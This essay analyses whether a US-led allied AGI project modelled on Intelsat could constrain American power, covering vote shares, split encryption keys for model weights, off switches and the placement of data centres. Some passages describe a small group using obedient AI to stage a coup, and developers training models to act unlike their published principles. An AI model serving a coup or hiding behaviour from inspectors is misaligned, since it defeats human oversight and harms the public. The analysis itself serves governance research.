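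Power could also shift faster than governments can renegotiate. The members of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, began talks on a permanent agreement in February 1969, and it took effect four years later. Forethought estimates that machines and other physical capital might double in about a year once AGI exists. If the American economy doubled every year and a partner's economy, initially the same size, doubled every two years, the American economy would be four times as large as its partner's after four years.

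The best reason to doubt this is that countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did. Washington could slow the copying only by blocking sales that its own companies want to make, and Forethought thinks many Americans would dislike excluding other democracies to dominate them. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. American limits on what allies may buy or learn would be a warning sign. The chip rule that Washington issued and abandoned in 2025, which capped sales to Poland, was a mild example.

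### What can the allies see?

A government can't veto something it doesn't know about. Dropping an atomic bomb was a single act that everyone would notice, so a rule requiring consent was easy to apply. An advanced AI could carry out millions of tasks a day on secure networks, including hacking, planning and weapons design. The allies would have to agree on which of these needed consent, and then find out when the United States was doing them.

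The models also belong to companies. Britain tests some of them before release, but only by voluntary agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a company's AGI might by default obey the chief executive or whoever controls the company. The paper expects a government to step in before the company becomes too powerful, probably in haste and without other countries. An ally's arrangements with the company might not survive such a takeover.

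Above all, the allies would need to check whose orders the AI follows. Forethought's 2026 proposal includes a draft treaty that limits the written principles guiding the AI, for instance to stop it being loyal to any one country or person. But developers can train a model to behave differently from its published principles, so the allies would need access to the training itself. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed would help if some of them answered to allied governments. If allied inspectors could examine unreleased models and had stopped at least one thing Washington wanted, that would be good evidence that they could see enough.

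### Would American institutions protect the allies?

Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member fears losing power to the others, so it will demand checks. Leaders with authoritarian aims are also fairly unusual in democracies, so they are unlikely to dominate a group of leaders.

To illustrate the second argument, suppose nine governments each have an independent 10 percent chance of having an authoritarian leader. A coalition run by the United States alone would then have a 10 percent chance of being under authoritarian control. The chance that at least five of the nine leaders are authoritarian is less than one in a thousand. In reality the chances are not independent, because political movements spread between countries. The argument fails if one country has most of the votes. Forethought's own proposal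 gives the United States 52 percent, so the American president would decide any ordinary question alone.

American courts, legislators and voters might still stop such a president. But they can do this only if the government needs people who can refuse its orders, and AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials who now carry them out. Forethought's paper on growth considers a small group that stages a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. *How to make the future better* proposes limiting uses of AI that would help with a coup, and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single supplier can help a group seize power.

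Voters in the likely member countries are more attached to democracy than people elsewhere. In a survey of 24 countries cited in *AGI and World Government*, 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

However, Americans could keep their own democracy and still take away their allies' say, as Britain found with the atomic bomb. American institutions would protect the allies better if a law required the allies' consent to particular uses of AI and a president had obeyed it when he would have preferred not to, though Congress could still repeal the law.

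### What if China can still fight back?

If China fell behind but kept a working nuclear arsenal, the United States would still have reason to want allied radars, ports and factories. Phillips and Wolford's reasoning would also apply, since a quarrel among the winners would give China an opening. If the coalition could disarm China safely, the allies would lose both protections. A better way to judge the allies' position than comparing AI models is therefore to ask whether an attack on China would still put American cities at serious risk.

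A strong coalition would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. They might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips to restrain a single country that led in AI. *AGI and World Government* notes that this would work less well against a group that contained the whole chip supply chain. By joining, the Netherlands and Japan would help protect the coalition from outside pressure, so more would depend on its internal checks.

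Habits of consultation might slow the coalition's leader down, but NATO's record gives little reason to rely on them. There would be more reason to if the United States gave up something it wanted to do and could do alone without losing anything tangible. Greenland is the closest case so far, but nobody outside Trump's circle knows why he settled.

### What happened to Intelsat

The best-known design for binding the leader in advance is Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite network. The United States was well ahead in the technology and faced little pressure to share control. Forethought explains that the United States shared it anyway because a system imposed by one country would have spoiled the propaganda victory it wanted over the Soviet Union, and because it needed other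 countries to host ground stations.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1 percent, and the rules kept it above 50.5 percent however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members, which required some European support. For a few of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

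The 1973 agreement capped the American share at 40 percent and took management of the network away from Comsat, an American company. This is an example of a leader giving up control on terms it had accepted earlier. But in 1964 all the parties had expected the American technological lead to shrink. The United States used its early control to get the type of satellite it wanted, and cared less about what came later.

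The voting rules did not cover everything that mattered. Armed forces built their own satellite systems outside Intelsat. On 28 November 1984, President Reagan declared in *Presidential Determination No. 85-2* that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest", though he promised to consult Intelsat. According to *The New Cable-TV Act*, a column from the time, Intelsat had campaigned for two years to prevent the order and was urging its members to block new systems.

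Even then, the United States could not act entirely alone. An international satellite link needs a station at each end, so the White House told regulators to license only companies that had signed an agreement with a foreign telecommunications authority. But companies found partners, and GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, dates the first launches by a private global competitor, PanAmSat, to 1988.

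In 1999 Intelsat decided to become a private company, partly because its managers found decision-making among governments too slow. A U.S. Senate report argued that private companies would now take financial risks that only governments had once accepted. Congress then set terms for the change in the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), and American regulators tied the new company's licences to those terms. Intelsat had 148 member countries when it became private in 2001, but U.S. law did much to shape the company that replaced it.

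Reagan decided to allow competitors to Intelsat while the Cold War was still going on. By then American companies wanted to compete with it, and it had long since achieved its founders' main aim, a global network. Forethought lists the end of the Cold War among the reasons the United States lost interest in Intelsat, but that can't explain Reagan's earlier decision. The United States never had to overturn the votes in Intelsat, because it could make them matter less by allowing competitors outside the organisation.

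### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought proposes nine founding members for its AI project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal would divide ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the project's rules on training AI | 10% |
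| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States would decide them. Major decisions, such as what principles to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need about 15 percentage points of the vote from other members to reach two thirds. Opponents could block it only with more than a third of all votes, or about 69 percent of the votes outside the United States. The figure for important decisions at Intelsat was almost the same. The rule about founders is a much stronger check, because any four of the other eight founders could block a major decision.

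However, the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out the rule about founders and requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points set aside for later investors, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold two thirds of the votes by itself. It would also hold two thirds at the start, before later investors bought anything, unless unsold shares counted in the total. Since amending the treaty takes the same two thirds, the United States could then rewrite the rules alone. The allies would therefore need the rule about founders in the treaty itself.

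The proposal would also ask members to stop training their most advanced AI outside the project. That would prevent a race among them, but junior members would give up any programme of their own in return for votes and a share of the profits. Athens's allies made a similar trade when they gave up their ships.

### What could the United States undo alone?

Votes, shared laboratories and the other designs look very different if the United States has already won and wants to be free of them.

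| Design | Could the United States undo it alone? | What would that cost it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | Yes, by acting outside the organisation | Its partners' money and goodwill |
| Shared profits or access to AI | Yes, by stopping payments or switching off access | Some customers, and help from allies |
| A joint laboratory | It could expel foreign staff but not remove what they know | Their skills, if AI has not replaced them |
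| Shared custody of the AI model | Partly, by copying it in use or training another | Months of work, or less |
| Off switches in American data centres | Yes, with enough time to disconnect them | Possible early discovery |
| Data centres in allied countries | Only by force, sabotage or cutting off support | A large part of the project's computing power |
| Allies' own copies of the AI, with computers to run them | No, though it could let them go out of date | An open break with its allies |

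Weighted votes alone are a weak check. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had them from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where both were designed, as an example of allies planning for the peace while still at war. Both organisations still exist, but in August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central promise of the Bretton Woods system, without the consent of the IMF or his allies. The other governments complained and then negotiated new exchange rates.

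Sharing money or access has a similar weakness. A yearly payment lasts only as long as the payer chooses, and an American company can cut off allies' access to an AI model it runs on its own computers. Allies would be safer if they owned assets in their own countries, such as factories that could run without American software.

In a joint laboratory, allied scientists would learn how to build the AI themselves and could take that knowledge home, as British scientists did from Los Alamos. The knowledge would give their countries less protection if AI did most of the research, and little protection if they didn't have enough chips to use it.

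Shared custody is meant to stop the United States from taking the finished AI for itself. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and dividing them so that two thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can use them. Cryptographers can split a key into nine pieces, one for each founder, so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing. The United States would need five partners to unlock the stored model, but any six of its eight partners could unlock it without the United States, a condition the US government would be hard to persuade to accept.

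Splitting the key protects the model while in storage. A data centre has to unlock the model to run it, at least inside the chips, and whoever controls the building may be able to take a copy. Chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs, but the allies would have to trust hardware designed by American companies. The United States could also train a replacement. If the project needed four months with all its computing power, the United States could repeat the work in about eight months with half that power, or sooner if it took over private data centres.

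Forethought would therefore put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give every founder's leadership access to off switches. Engineers in the United States could disconnect the switches there, but that would take time, and the allies might notice. The centres abroad would be harder to seize, since the United States would have to attack an ally or persuade it to give them up. But the project wouldn't include all of the world's computing power. Suppose it had 50 units in the United States and 50 elsewhere, and American companies had another 150 for other work. If the coalition split, the United States could have 200 units and the allies 50.

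The United States could undo every design in the table alone, except the one in which allies already have working copies of the weights and can run them. *AGI and World Government* mentions giving the weights to political leaders as one way a winning project might hand back power. But the choice would then belong to the winner, so allies would need their copies beforehand. They would also need regular updates, much as Britain needs American help to maintain its missiles. Each extra copy makes theft easier. A commenter on a forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a project with many members might be unable to keep its technology secret, and that this alone could make it a bad idea.

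Most of the other designs would delay or expose a break, which is useful while the allies can still respond, for example by stopping chip supplies. If the United States waited until it had enough chips and a decisive lead, the allies could do little even with an early warning. In its 2025 paper, Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce members' commitments once one member has such an advantage.

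### Would vetoes lose the race?

A coalition that must consult nine governments may move too slowly to win. Forethought lists this as one of the main drawbacks of a joint project and adds that a badly run project could lose control of its AI. If six decisions were disputed one after another and each dispute took 60 days, the coalition would lose about a year, enough to erase the smaller lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

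The proposal tries to limit the damage by saving the strong veto for a few major questions and letting the United States decide the rest. Members could also discuss several questions at once. Forethought expects pooling to allow training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which might save more time than the vetoes take, though nobody has tested this.

A veto is also meant to cause some delay. Forethought wants the project to be able to stop for months at a time if its AI is becoming dangerous, and a government that fears falling behind may not stop on its own. The delay could be worth it for the release of a powerful new model, but probably not for routine chip purchases.

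If the coalition raced first and added the vetoes after victory, the United States would be granting them when it needed its allies least. Intelsat's members left their permanent terms until later, and the smaller members gained by waiting because the American lead was shrinking. Forethought's AI treaty would likewise put off permanent terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. If the American lead in AI grew in the meantime, the allies would bargain from a weaker position than they have now.

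*How to make the future better* also favours temporary rules that members must renew, because nobody knows yet how such a project should be governed. If failure to renew them left the United States free to do as it liked, it would only have to wait for them to expire. The allies would be in a stronger position if the old limits stayed in force until everyone agreed on new ones. They would be stronger still if the shared data centres also stopped running in the meantime, provided that the United States could not restart them alone.
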